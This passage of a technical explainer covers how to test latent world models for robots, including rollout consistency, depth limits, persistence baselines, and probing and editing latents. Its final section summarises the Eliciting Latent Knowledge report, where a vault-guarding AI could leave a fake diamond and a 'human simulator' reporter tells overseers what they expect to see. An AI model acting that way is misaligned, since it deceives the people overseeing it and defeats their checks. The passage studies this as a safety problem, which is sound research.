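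where $\bar z_k$ is the average observed latent at that depth. This is R² with the observed latent as the true value, so a faithful model scores 1 at every depth. The calculation needs no probe and no measured values, only recorded observations and actions.

The formula gives more weight to the numbers in the latent that vary most. Suppose a latent has two numbers, one with a variance of 9 that the model predicts with an R² of 0.9, and one with a variance of 1 that it predicts with an R² of 0.1. LRC is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the second number records where the glass is, LRC is high even though the model barely predicts the glass's position.

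Random events can also give a perfect model a low score. Suppose a ball goes left (−1) or right (+1) with equal probability. A perfect model that predicts the average, 0, gets an R² of 0. If it predicts a random draw instead, it is right half of the time and off by 2 otherwise, which gives an R² of −1. For DreamerV3, which draws random codes, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider averaged 500 rollouts from the same start. This is reasonable in their test environments, where nothing is random, but in a random environment a low LRC doesn't by itself show that the model is wrong.

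Latent spaces also differ in shape between models, so an LRC of 0.6 may not mean the same in each. To check, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider fitted nonlinear probes on observed latents, applied them to the simulated ones, and computed R² against the simulator's true states, a measure they call physical rollout consistency. Averaged over depths 1 to 30, the models ranked in much the same order on both measures, with a Spearman correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be an identical ranking. Two other ways of comparing latents, cosine similarity and plain distance, agreed less well with physical rollout consistency, at 0.78 and 0.71.

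For models trained on images, the physical scores were less extreme than the LRC scores, and most of these models did better on the physical measure. Some of what they predict badly is therefore irrelevant to the physical state. As in the pole example, however, the probes may misread latents that have drifted.

### Why both measures are needed

A bad encoder can easily get a high LRC. For example, a latent that recorded only the background color would be easy to predict at any depth, and it would take a decoding test to show that it recorded nothing else. Good decoding isn't enough either, because the rollout can still follow the wrong dynamics.

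That happened when Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise to the transitions of a perfect simulator and the probes still scored 1. They also tried adding noise to the encoder instead. In both tests they planned with the simulator of CartPole, in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it:

| What they damaged | Nonlinear decoding | LRC at depth 30 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions | Stays perfect | Falls | Falls |
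| Encoder | Stays high | Collapses | Can stay high |

In the encoder results, LRC collapsed even though the dynamics were exact, because the rollout amplified small errors in the starting state. A low LRC therefore shows that simulated and observed latents disagree, but a slightly wrong starting state can be the cause. Reward could stay high because the planner encoded a new observation at every decision, so errors had little time to grow.

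### What three world models got right

With these measures, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simulated tasks, CartPole, Pendulum and Reacher. In Pendulum, a motor has to swing a hanging pole upright. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to touch a target. They trained each model on two kinds of input, camera images and the simulator's true state, which includes velocities. LeWorldModel accepts only images, so they wrote a version of it that accepts states. They did four training runs for each combination of model, task and input, which produced 72 trained models.

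The table gives results for CartPole. The velocity error is a percentage of the error of a probe fitted to shuffled labels.

| Model | LRC at depth 10, states | LRC at depth 30, states | LRC at depth 10, images | Velocity error, states | Velocity error, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| LeWorldModel | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.7% | 10.2% |

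Rollouts stayed accurate for much longer in models trained on states than in models trained on images. When trained on images, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 had drifted far by depth 10, and the difference between image and state models appeared within 30 steps across the three tasks. The image models' latents represented velocities least accurately. Across models and tasks, probe errors were 3–22% for velocities and 0–7% for positions. A probe can therefore read the pole's position accurately at a depth where it can no longer accurately read how fast the pole is falling.

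Reward was a poor guide to rollout accuracy. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned to solve the tasks from images even though their rollouts were inaccurate after a few steps. On CartPole from images, LeWorldModel had an LRC of 0.97 at depth 10 but a reward of only about 150, compared with 757 from states. The swing-up takes much longer than ten steps, so accurate short rollouts weren't enough to plan it.

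TD-MPC2 can plan with a model that doesn't predict well because it looks only three steps ahead and uses its value head to estimate the reward after that. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the reward, value and policy heads and planned with the frozen dynamics model alone, using a probe to score each simulated step. With models trained on states, this planner matched the original controller on Pendulum and CartPole once it looked 20 to 50 steps ahead, earning a reward of about 900 out of a maximum of about 1,000. With models trained on images, it reached at most about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. On Reacher, which requires looking only one step ahead, both kinds of model reached about 950.

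Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found the same mismatch in a much larger model, a published 317-million-parameter version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks. Reward and LRC at depth 30 were uncorrelated across the tasks (−0.11, easily explained by chance). Most of the walking tasks had nearly the maximum reward and an LRC close to zero. LRC was lower for bodies with more moving parts. On walking and hopping tasks, rollouts became inaccurate within a few steps, even though the model was trained on simulator states rather than images.

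The test episodes used random actions, but a trained agent mostly visits situations that suit its task, so the researchers repeated the tests on episodes from each model's own controller. LRC was the same or lower in every case but one. LeWorldModel's rollouts from images on Reacher collapsed within a few steps on random episodes but leveled off at an LRC of about 0.7 on episodes from its own controller.

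### Missing velocities and scrambled states

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider ran two further experiments on CartPole to find out why images are so much harder. In one, they retrained the image models with the true velocities as an extra input to the encoder. The models received velocities only with real observations and had to predict them during the rollout.

| Input | TD-MPC2, LRC at depth 10 | TD-MPC2, velocity error | LeWorldModel, LRC at depth 10 | LeWorldModel, velocity error |
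|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 0.28 | 131% | 0.79 | 130% |
| Three frames | 0.30 | 11.5% | 0.97 | 10.2% |
| One frame and velocities | 0.80 | 1.8% | 0.99 | 1.3% |
| Three frames and velocities | 0.81 | 1.9% | 1.00 | 1.3% |

Missing velocities explain much of TD-MPC2's poor rollouts, since supplying them raised its LRC from 0.30 to 0.81. But the version with one frame and velocities fell from an LRC of 0.80 at depth 10 to 0.05 at depth 30, and it still earned a reward of 865. LeWorldModel's rollouts became nearly perfect, but its reward stayed below 200.

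The top row also shows why LRC needs to be paired with a decoding test. LeWorldModel's LRC at depth 10 was 0.79 even though its latents from a single frame held no usable velocity information.

DreamerV3 did not benefit. Its velocity error fell only from 9.5% to 8.1%, and its LRC at depth 10 dropped from 0.64 to 0.38. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest this is partly because the velocities reach $q$, the distribution that uses the observation, but not $p$, which predicts without it.

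The other experiment tested whether models struggle with images simply because pixels are a complicated function of the physical state. The researchers replaced the images with the five numbers of CartPole's true state, scrambled by up to three layers of a fixed network. The scrambling is reversible, so the input always contains the complete state. LeWorldModel solved the task with zero or one layer and failed with two or three, and its LRC fell along with its reward. The error in decoded positions was about 0.5% with one layer and over 1.5% with two, compared with slightly over 1% for images.

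A rollout can amplify even a 1.5% error in its starting state, as it did with the damaged encoder. The experiment also rules out the explanation that a rollout went wrong because the camera showed too little. A model can fail to learn the dynamics although its input contains everything it needs.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the idea that good control implies an accurate world model, not as proof that every latent world model fails in this way. They tested three families of models, and their three main environments are simple and deterministic. They leave open what happens in environments that are random, only partly visible to the model, or much more complex, all of which describe a kitchen.

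### Setting a depth limit

A robot's operator needs to know how many steps of a rollout to trust. The operator can set a depth limit at the last step before the error in a quantity exceeds what they can accept. Each quantity needs its own limit, since the reading of a glass's position may stay accurate to within 1 centimeter for six steps while the reading of its speed becomes useless after two.

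Forecasters of chaotic systems report how long a prediction stays accurate as the valid prediction time. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* defines it as the time when the typical error first reaches half the standard deviation of the true values, which corresponds to an R² of 0.75. For a chaotic wave equation, an ordinary latent model reached that point after 3.87 time units, or about 39 steps. Also training the decoder on rollouts extended this to 6.97 time units. The same method applies to a robot, though an error limit in centimeters or degrees is more useful there than half a standard deviation.

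The limit has to come from real rollouts at every depth, because accuracy at depth 1 doesn't determine it. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) analyzes how errors accumulate when the dynamics model adds an error of at most $\epsilon$ per step and multiplies any existing difference between two latents by at most $L$. After $k$ steps, the error is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1})$$

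With $\epsilon = 0.3$, this gives:

| $L$ | Depth 1 | Depth 10 | Depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 17.2 |

All three models look identical at depth 1. These are upper bounds on error, so real errors may be much smaller, but the pattern makes physical sense. A small error in the angle of a hanging pole tends to die out, while the same error in a pole balanced upright grows until the pole falls the wrong way. One model can therefore have a long limit in one part of a task and a short limit in another.

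### Comparing with no change at all

A rollout is worth reading only if it beats a trivial forecast. The usual choice is persistence, which assumes that nothing changes after the last observation. *Does Depth Survive Composition, and Can a Router Use It?* (2026) turns the comparison into a skill score:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the rollout}}{\text{error of persistence}}$$

A rollout scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it is no better than persistence, which assumes nothing changes. At ten steps, the paper's model scored 0.998 on a simulated acrobot and 0.760 on a running humanoid. Raw errors would have been misleading because they also depend on how much the system moves. On a task where a cart balances a pole, persistence had a latent-space error of only 0.091 because a balanced pole hardly moves, while the trained model's error on the humanoid was 0.442.

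This matters especially for accidents. In most recordings, nobody touches the glass, so a model that always predicts the glass will stay in place will have a small average error and a high depth limit. The depth limit for the glass should come from episodes in which it moves.

Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, provide a good example of a limit that only the baseline reveals. They trained TD-MPC2 on the pendulum task in seven settings, with five training runs each, and scored whole simulated paths so that persistence gets exactly 0. They also built a memorizer, which looks up the most similar recorded situation and copies what happened next. The scores for the standard setting were:

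| Depth | TD-MPC2 | Best trivial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.47 (memorizer) |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.28 (memorizer) |
| 25 | −0.01 | 0 (persistence) |

At depth 10, TD-MPC2 was reliably better than the memorizer in six of the seven settings. At depth 25, it was not reliably better than persistence in any of them, so its reliable advantage ends somewhere between 10 and 25 steps. At depth 5, it was reliably better than the memorizer in only two settings, because copying from memory works well over such a short time. Comparing the model only with persistence would have made it look better than it was.

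Even the 0.58 at depth 10 is modest. When Francisco and colleagues altered the true simulator's physical constants, it scored about 0.59 with a gravity term that could be wrong by a factor of up to 2.7. They warn that this doesn't mean TD-MPC2 models the physics equally badly, since different errors can produce the same score. Their measure also ignores timing, so a pendulum that swings along the right path too late still scores well. Someone who wants to know where the pendulum is at step 10 needs a measure that compares the two paths step by step.

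Some models don't beat persistence, which predicts that the state won't change, at the depth where people want to use them. On the wave equation, persistence reached the error threshold after 2.4 time units. As the ordinary model's latent grew from 16 to 48 numbers, its valid prediction time fell from 3.00 to 2.27, so the largest version did worse than persistence.

### When a limit stops applying

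A depth limit holds for conditions like those in the test episodes. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) changed the floor friction for a simulated walking robot controlled by DreamerV3. On a slippery floor, the robot's gait collapsed and its reward fell from about 650 to about 200. They then started rollouts from five observations on each floor and measured how far each predicted step departed from motion at constant velocity. Over 64 steps, this measure hardly changed with friction, so by this test the model kept predicting much the same walk even when the robot was slipping.

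Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge that five observations cover less than one stride, which may be too little to show that the floor was slippery. Either way, an operator can't trust a limit measured on a dry floor when the floor is wet.

Prediction accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. In Push-T, Cheung and He divided the table into areas where the block appeared often or rarely in the training data. The rare areas were mostly near the edges. Predictions there were less accurate, and planning with the original model succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 100% in the common areas. A glass is also most likely to fall near the edge of a table, so that area deserves its own depth limit.

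### Catching drift during use

A robot can't compute LRC for a plan it hasn't carried out, because the observed latent for step 10 doesn't exist until step 10 has happened. It can compare several predictions instead. Several random rollouts of one model show the range of outcomes it predicts, but they share its mistakes. Predictions from several trained models can also differ on what they couldn't learn from the training data.

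Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found that such disagreement can disappear while errors are still growing. They trained Dreamer-type models on four control tasks, along with five small networks that each predicted the next latent. Disagreement among the five was high at the start of rollouts from unfamiliar situations, as it should be, but it quickly fell to normal levels while the error in the simulated body's position kept growing over the 50 steps.

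Berger and colleagues explain the growing gap between disagreement and error as the result of rollouts drifting toward situations that were common in training, where all five networks agree. The simulated body then moves in a familiar and plausible way, but no longer as the real one would. In these models, familiar situations also tended to be successful ones, so the rollouts predicted too much reward. The researchers measured the gap directly, but their evidence for the drift comes from two-dimensional plots of the latents, which they treat as an observation rather than proof.

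High disagreement is therefore a good reason to distrust a rollout, especially in its first steps, but low disagreement at step 40 is only weak evidence that the rollout is accurate. The five networks were also all applied to the same rollout. Separate world models, each running its own rollout, might disagree more, though models with the same training data could drift toward the same familiar situations. Failed rollouts can look visibly wrong, as when MuZero's decoded boards became blurry, but those of a Dreamer-type model show no such sign.

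Predictions are more dependable soon after a real observation. When Berger and colleagues refreshed the latent with a real observation before every prediction, errors stayed small for familiar starts and shrank for unfamiliar ones as more observations came in. A robot should start a new rollout whenever it has a new camera frame and replace the old readings with the new ones. If the depth limit for the glass is six steps and the plan has ten, the operator can check the first six, let the robot carry out three or four of them, and read the rest from a new rollout. This works only if the robot can still stop after those three or four steps. If it will already be swinging a full glass by then, the operator needs a more accurate model or a slower movement.

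## Testing whether the model uses what is read

An accurate reading may have no bearing on what the model predicts. Suppose a robot's plan includes nudging a glass, and someone fits a probe to read from the latent state whether the glass is full. Two mismatches are possible:

- The probe correctly reads "full", but the model predicts the same movement for a full glass as for an empty one.
- The probe can't tell full from empty, but the model correctly predicts that the empty glass will slide further.

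In the first case, a person who saw the reading would wrongly assume that the forecast takes the water into account. In the second, they would wrongly conclude that the model ignores it. Probe scores can't reveal either mistake. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's latent rollout consistency can't either, because it compares whole latents and doesn't show which quantities a forecast depends on.

### Changing one thing at a time

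To find out whether a forecast depends on a quantity, one can change the quantity and see what happens to the forecast. With a simulator, this takes four steps:

1. Set up two situations that differ only in that quantity.
2. Give the model the observations from each, then roll it forward with the same actions.
3. Run the simulator forward with those actions too.
4. Compare the difference between the two forecasts with the difference between the two true outcomes.

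If a nudge moves an empty glass 6 centimeters and a full one 2 centimeters, the true difference is 4 centimeters. A model that predicts 5 and 4 centimeters has a difference of 1 centimeter, only a quarter of the true effect. The observations before the nudge must reveal how full the glass is, or no model could pass the test. If the glass is opaque, the robot has to touch it first.

This procedure tests the encoder and the dynamics model together. To test what a latent state contributes, one can edit it directly. For example, one can move the glass 3 centimeters towards the edge in the simulator, change the latent state so that the probe's reading moves by the same amount, and continue both rollouts. If the simulated glass now falls at step 4, the model's glass should too.

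Such an edit needs to be compared with edits of the same size in random directions, a control that Zhang's edits of IRIS lacked. If the random edits make the glass fall off the table just as often, the effect isn't specific to the probe's direction.

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, compared edited forecasts with an edited simulator in two kinds of environment. They trained the same transformer design on Othello, three simplified versions of it, and Rayworld, a world of moving discs. In Othello, they flipped the color of one disc after 20 moves and checked whether the predicted moves suited the new board.

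Probes read the state accurately in every model, but each simplification of Othello's rules made the edits less effective. In the version without flipping, a disc's color depends only on its square, so a probe can get every color right by detecting which squares are occupied, even though the model doesn't need to track colors separately. An edit to a disc's color may therefore have no separate color representation to change.

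In Rayworld, two discs move at constant speed, and the model receives a one-dimensional image made by 128 rays. Brodjian and colleagues tried to move a disc in two ways. The first makes the smallest change to the latent $z$ that brings a linear probe's reading to the desired state $s^*$:

$$z^* = z + W^{+}\left(s^* - (Wz + b)\right)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and offset, and the pseudoinverse $W^{+}$ converts a change in the reading into a change in the latent. The other method uses an auxiliary encoder to map the simulator's state directly to a latent, which replaces the original latent at one layer.

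Editing the discs' positions through the probes failed, but editing them through the auxiliary encoder worked, even though that encoder predicted the model's real latents poorly. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that the model shifts its recent images along and refines them into the next one, rather than computing with positions. On this account, the auxiliary encoder supplies something close to the unfinished image. A failed edit along a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that the forecast doesn't depend on a quantity, since another kind of edit may still work.

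### Objects that look the same

The simulated environment PokeWorld was built to separate what a latent contains from what the forecasts depend on. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues describe a robot finger that pushes a single object around a flat arena. The object's mass $m$, drag $\gamma$ and stiffness $k$ change from episode to episode, but its appearance doesn't. Its velocity $v$ follows

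$$m\dot v = f_c - \gamma m v + f_w, \qquad f_c = k\,d^{3/2}\,n$$

where $f_c$ is the force from the finger, $f_w$ is the force from a wall, $d$ is how far the finger presses into the object, and $n$ is the direction of contact. Each property leaves a different trace. Mass determines how much a push changes the object's speed. Drag determines how quickly a gliding object slows down, whatever its mass. Stiffness makes the contact force peak higher and shorter but hardly affects the object's motion.

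A probe might fail to read stiffness because the latent doesn't encode it or because the sensor data never contained information about it. To distinguish these cases, Tan and colleagues trained a separate recurrent network to estimate each property directly from 16 steps of sensor data. They used its R² on new episodes as the recovery reference. They then trained JEPA world models that differed in which sensors they received and which sensor readings they had to predict. All the models received images and actions and predicted encodings of future frames.

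The table shows how well linear probes read each property when the finger had touched the object:

| Sensor inputs besides images | Sensor readings to predict | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Finger's motion, touch | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| None | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Finger's motion, touch | Finger's motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
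| Recovery reference, all sensors | | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

Stiffness could not be read from a model that received touch but didn't have to predict it, while a model that had to predict touch from images alone reached a stiffness score of 0.43. The loss explains the difference. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of the possible outcomes, so encoding a property helps only if it changes that average. Stiffness barely changes the object's position in future frames, but it does change the peak force. When Tan and colleagues excluded touch errors during contact from the loss, the stiffness score of the model with all sensors fell from 0.49 to 0.00 in a single training run.

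Nonlinear probes didn't recover the missing stiffness either, but they are a weak check here. They scored 0.00 on mass for the model in the second row, where the linear probe scored 0.21, and a well-fitted nonlinear probe should do at least as well as a linear one.

The reference of 0.78 is one network's score, not an upper limit on what a model could infer, and that network also received touch data. When given only the actions and the object's path, it scored −0.03 on stiffness, well below the 0.43 of the world model that received only images, possibly because whole frames also show how far the finger presses in. A score near the reference is good evidence that the latent kept the information in the sensor data, but a low reference doesn't prove that the data contained none.

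### Predicting further ahead

How far ahead a model has to predict also affects what a probe can read. Tan and colleagues compared image-only models that predicted one step ahead with models that predicted 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead:

| Setting | Position, 1 step | Position, 1, 4 and 16 steps | Velocity, 1 step | Velocity, 1, 4 and 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, strong regularization | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
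| Images, weak regularization | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Images and frame differences, weak regularization | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

The position score jumped from 0.05 to 0.90 only when SIGReg, the regularization term that spreads out a JEPA's latents, was strong. When it was weak, predicting one step ahead already gave a score of 0.85. The velocity score improved more consistently, which makes sense because a small difference in speed hardly changes the next frame but noticeably changes the object's position after 16 frames.

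The longer-range models also had more prediction heads, which alone could have helped. As a control, Tan and colleagues trained models with three heads that all predicted the next frame. With strong regularization, the score for position rose only to 0.34 on average and varied a lot between training runs. Most of the improvement therefore came from predicting further ahead.

### Measuring dependence with slopes

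To measure whether forecasts depend on a property, Tan and colleagues fit a regression that estimates how much the forecast $\hat y$ changes when the property $\theta$ increases by one unit, with the starting situation and the other properties held constant. They do the same for the true outcome $y$ and divide one slope by the other:

$$S = \frac{\beta_{\hat y \mid \theta}}{\beta_{y \mid \theta}}$$

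A ratio of 1 means the forecast changes with the property as much as the real outcome does. A ratio of 0 means the forecast does not change with the property, and a negative ratio means it changes in the wrong direction.

Suppose an object gliding at one unit per second travels 0.55 units in 16 steps if its drag is 1, and 0.30 units if its drag is 3. If the model predicts 0.50 and 0.24, the slope ratio is 0.26/0.25 = 1.04, although both predictions are too short. The ratio measures how strongly the predictions depend on drag, not how accurate they are, so it has to be reported with the error.

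The model with all sensors as inputs and targets behaved similarly. As drag increased, its forecast glides shortened at almost exactly the true rate (slope ratio 1.04), though they were somewhat too short overall. Yet linear probes recovered drag poorly from its latents. The probe score was 0.12 during contact and higher on glides, but still well below the 0.99 reference for near-perfect recovery.

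One plausible explanation is that the latent contains the object's recent speeds rather than its drag. Drag depends on the ratio of those speeds, so a drop from 10 to 9 centimeters per second implies the same drag as a drop from 20 to 18. A linear probe can't compute a ratio, but the model can continue the slowdown without representing drag as a separate quantity.

Another of the paper's tests supports this. When the finger had just been pushing the object and then withdrew, the same model's forecasts had a slope ratio of about −0.03. The forecasts followed drag when the object was already slowing down, but not when there had been little slowing to observe. So despite the ratio of 1.04, it would be wrong to say that this model uses drag in general.

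The opposite mismatch appeared in a model with extra training targets that made each property easy to read. For drag, the target was the change in the logarithm of the object's speed, which is proportional to drag. Probes then read drag almost perfectly on the same glides, but the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further, when they actually stop sooner.

### Predicting the effect of a push

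This mismatch was less extreme for mass. Tan and colleagues compared a 16-step push with no force from the same starting situation, and measured how much the predicted effect depended on mass. On their error scale, 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 means predicting no effect.

| Model | Probe R² for mass | Slope ratio of the push effect | Error of the push effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary targets | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
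| Extra targets | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Given the true properties | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

The extra targets made mass much easier to read, but the model's predictions of a push's effect captured less than a quarter of the effect's true dependence on mass, and the prediction error didn't fall. Even the model that received the true mass captured only about half of that dependence.

To find out whether the latent or the prediction head was responsible, the researchers froze the model that had extra targets and trained new heads on it. A head trained to predict future latents had an error of 0.34, and giving it the true properties lowered this only to 0.33. A head trained directly to predict the difference the push makes had an error of 0.19. The latent therefore contained useful information that a head trained with the usual objective did not use.

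The same experiment shows why error alone is not enough. Heads trained on the push effect reached an error of 0.19 on both the model with ordinary targets and the model with extra targets, but the slope ratio was only 0.06 on the first, compared with 0.60 on the second. Only the second head depended much on mass, which matters for a light glass that slides further than usual.

A related failure is that the forecast barely depends on the action. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* calls this counterfactual collapse and measures it without choosing a physical quantity. Its score is the probability that the simulated latents of two plans with different outcomes are further apart than those of two plans with the same outcome, so 0.5 is chance. For pushing a partly hidden object, a model trained mainly on reconstruction scored 0.61, and one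 trained to separate plans with different outcomes scored 0.84. The score is a useful check before comparing readings from several plans, but it requires knowing the outcomes and doesn't show what distinguishes them.

### Force on a real robot

Tan and colleagues also trained models on recordings of real robot arms, which include camera images, the arm's pose and the force at its wrist. They tested them on tasks that were absent from training. The recordings don't include the objects' hidden properties, so the probes read force instead:

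| Inputs | Prediction targets besides encodings | Current force | Force 0.4 seconds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | None | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Images | Pose, force | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Images, pose, force | None | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Images, pose, force | Pose, force | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Images, pose, force (untrained network) | None | 0.91 | 0.38 |

Even the untrained network passed on enough of the force signal for a probe to read it. Training the network to predict only encodings of future frames made the signal unreadable, but adding force as a target kept it readable. For future force, the trained model scored 0.47, about the same as a network trained directly on the sensor history (0.46).

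The real data only partly reproduce the simulated result. In PokeWorld, predicting touch from images was enough to make stiffness readable. On the robot, predicting force from images didn't work, perhaps because a small grayscale image from one camera shows too little about force. Both experiments support training the model to predict any quantity people will need to read, and giving it a sensor for that quantity. The robot experiment measured only readability, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts depend on force.

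### Locating and editing motion in video models

In larger models, a probe's accuracy can depend on which layer it reads. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to every layer of two large video encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. One task was to distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to 85–95% roughly a third of the way through the network. It was highest in the middle layers and fell towards the output, so a probe on only the last layer would underestimate what the network computes.

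An object's speed could be read from the early layers, but its direction of motion could be read only from about the depth at which impossible events became detectable. To test whether both depend on the layers at that depth, Joseph and colleagues stopped those layers from combining information between nearby patches of the video. The damage was fairly specific to motion. The R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy at detecting impossible events fell from 78% to 62%, while accuracy at classifying still images stayed at about 33%.

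Editing the direction of motion was harder than reading it. The researchers fitted a probe, removed the directions in latent space that it used, and fitted another to what remained. They could repeat this dozens of times before the probes stopped working, so the network stores the information redundantly. Editing the latent along one probe's directions leaves the other copies unchanged.

They then tried to make videos of a ball rolling in eight directions all read as 90°. They measured the result with a separate probe, fitted to videos they hadn't used to construct the edit. Before editing, its readings were 82.9° from the target on average. Edits based on one to five probes left an error of over 50°, and edits based on 20 probes reduced it to 11.9°.

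The separate probe makes this good evidence that the edit changed more than the readings of the probes used to make it. It doesn't show that the model would predict a ball rolling in the new direction, because Joseph and colleagues tested encoders and ran no rollouts. Testing this in a world model would require passing the edited latent through the dynamics model and checking that the predicted ball ends up in the right place. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) also edits the internal representations of VideoMAE.

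### Does a useful edit need a name?

In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen ran this stricter test on a small recurrent model of two colliding objects. They edited its 192-number latent state once, then let the model run for 12 steps with no observations or further corrections.

To build the edit, they collected 1,024 pairs of latents, one for the original situation and one for the same situation with an object's velocity changed. They found the few directions that best captured the differences within the pairs. A linear map then converted the current state and a requested change in velocity into an amount to add along each direction.

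Edits in one or two directions didn't work reliably, so the next test used four. With four, the rollouts met the criteria in two of three newly trained models. The third fell short because only 71% of its rollouts passed in the cases without collisions. Random edits of equal size passed in none of the models, and edits aimed at the wrong object or made at the wrong time also failed.

The controls mattered even more when Liu and Chen tried to change an object's position. The edited rollouts passed the basic accuracy test in all three models, but so did rollouts with a random edit and rollouts with no edit, so passing the test didn't show that the position edit had worked.

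Liu and Chen argue that the directions needed for a successful edit don't have to match velocity or any other named variable. There is good reason to agree, since many arrangements of a latent state predict equally well. In Rayworld, an edit through a general map worked when edits along the position probes failed. The four directions also don't store velocity separately from the rest of the latent state. Liu and Chen estimate that about 98% of an edit's effect had spread to the rest of that state after one step.

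But this experiment only weakly supports the stronger view that names are unnecessary. Two objects moving in a plane have four velocity components, and the edits covered those components. The four directions could be mixtures of those components, which a change of coordinates would undo. The model had also trained on examples of changed velocities, so training may have created the directions. Liu and Chen didn't look for them in a version trained only on ordinary trajectories.

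Specifying the edit also still requires names. The linear map starts from a request such as "increase the first object's horizontal velocity", and the simulator needs the same request to produce the correct outcome. A set of unnamed directions may be enough to produce a different future, but someone inspecting a plan also needs to know how that future differs.

### Good predictions from a different state

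Nearly perfect predictions do not guarantee that a model represents the true state. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. The model predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

The next position depends on the planets' masses and their relative positions and velocities. The gravitational force depends only on the masses and relative positions. If the transformer had organized its knowledge around these quantities, it should have learned to predict the force easily. The researchers trained it further on examples of the force and then searched for a formula that matched its new predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$. For one sample of solar systems, the search found $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't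 include the distance. Other samples gave different formulas, none of which made physical sense. The same search found the correct law for a model given the true state.

Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It trains copies of a model on many small, artificial tasks whose answers depend only on the true state. A model that relies on the true state should give the same answers for inputs with the same state, and usually different answers for inputs with different states. The orbit model did poorly on this test.

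So did models trained on Othello, although about 90% or more of their top predictions were legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to output the board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. It had recovered enough of the position for its original task of predicting legal moves, but not enough to determine who was winning.

These experiments are strong evidence that a model can predict well without having learned the right state. They are less direct evidence about what the original forecasts depend on, because the further training changes the model. A model might also use a different state that is just as valid for its task.

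Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found signs of this in simpler orbit models. They varied how many past positions a transformer could use and fitted linear probes for two descriptions of the motion:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given only two positions, the model seems to compute the force, as Newton did. Given 100, it seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler did, and its predictions are more accurate. The model in the second row lacks a precise linear representation of the force, but an ellipse is a good basis for predicting the motion of an undisturbed planet.

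Liu and colleagues rely on probes, so they show which description can be read from the model but not which one it uses. Knocking the planet off course in the simulator could help decide. A model that computes the force would need only two new positions to predict the rest of the orbit. At that point, a model that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would still be using 98 from the old orbit, and its forecasts should be wrong until most of those have dropped out.

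## Decoders that report what people expect to see

When training data come from a simulator, probes and translators can learn from the true state. For a robot in a real kitchen, the labels often come from people who watched what happened, as with FOREWARN's handwritten descriptions of grasped cups. A readout trained on such labels may learn to predict what a person would say, which can differ from what the latent state contains if the camera images are misleading.

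*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, analyzes this problem using the example of an AI system that operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. A world model, called the predictor, takes the video so far and a sequence of actions, and predicts the video that will follow. The system tests many sequences in the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

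Some of those plans could leave a perfect fake on the pedestal. The predicted video would still show a diamond. A better decoder wouldn't help, because a decoder trained on camera images shows what the camera would show. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output network, the reporter, which takes the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People supply the training answers, but only for simple situations where they can be sure what happened.

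Two different reporters fit those answers. The direct translator infers the diamond's location from the predictor's state. The human simulator uses only the actions and predicted video from that state to predict what a person who watched the video would answer.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
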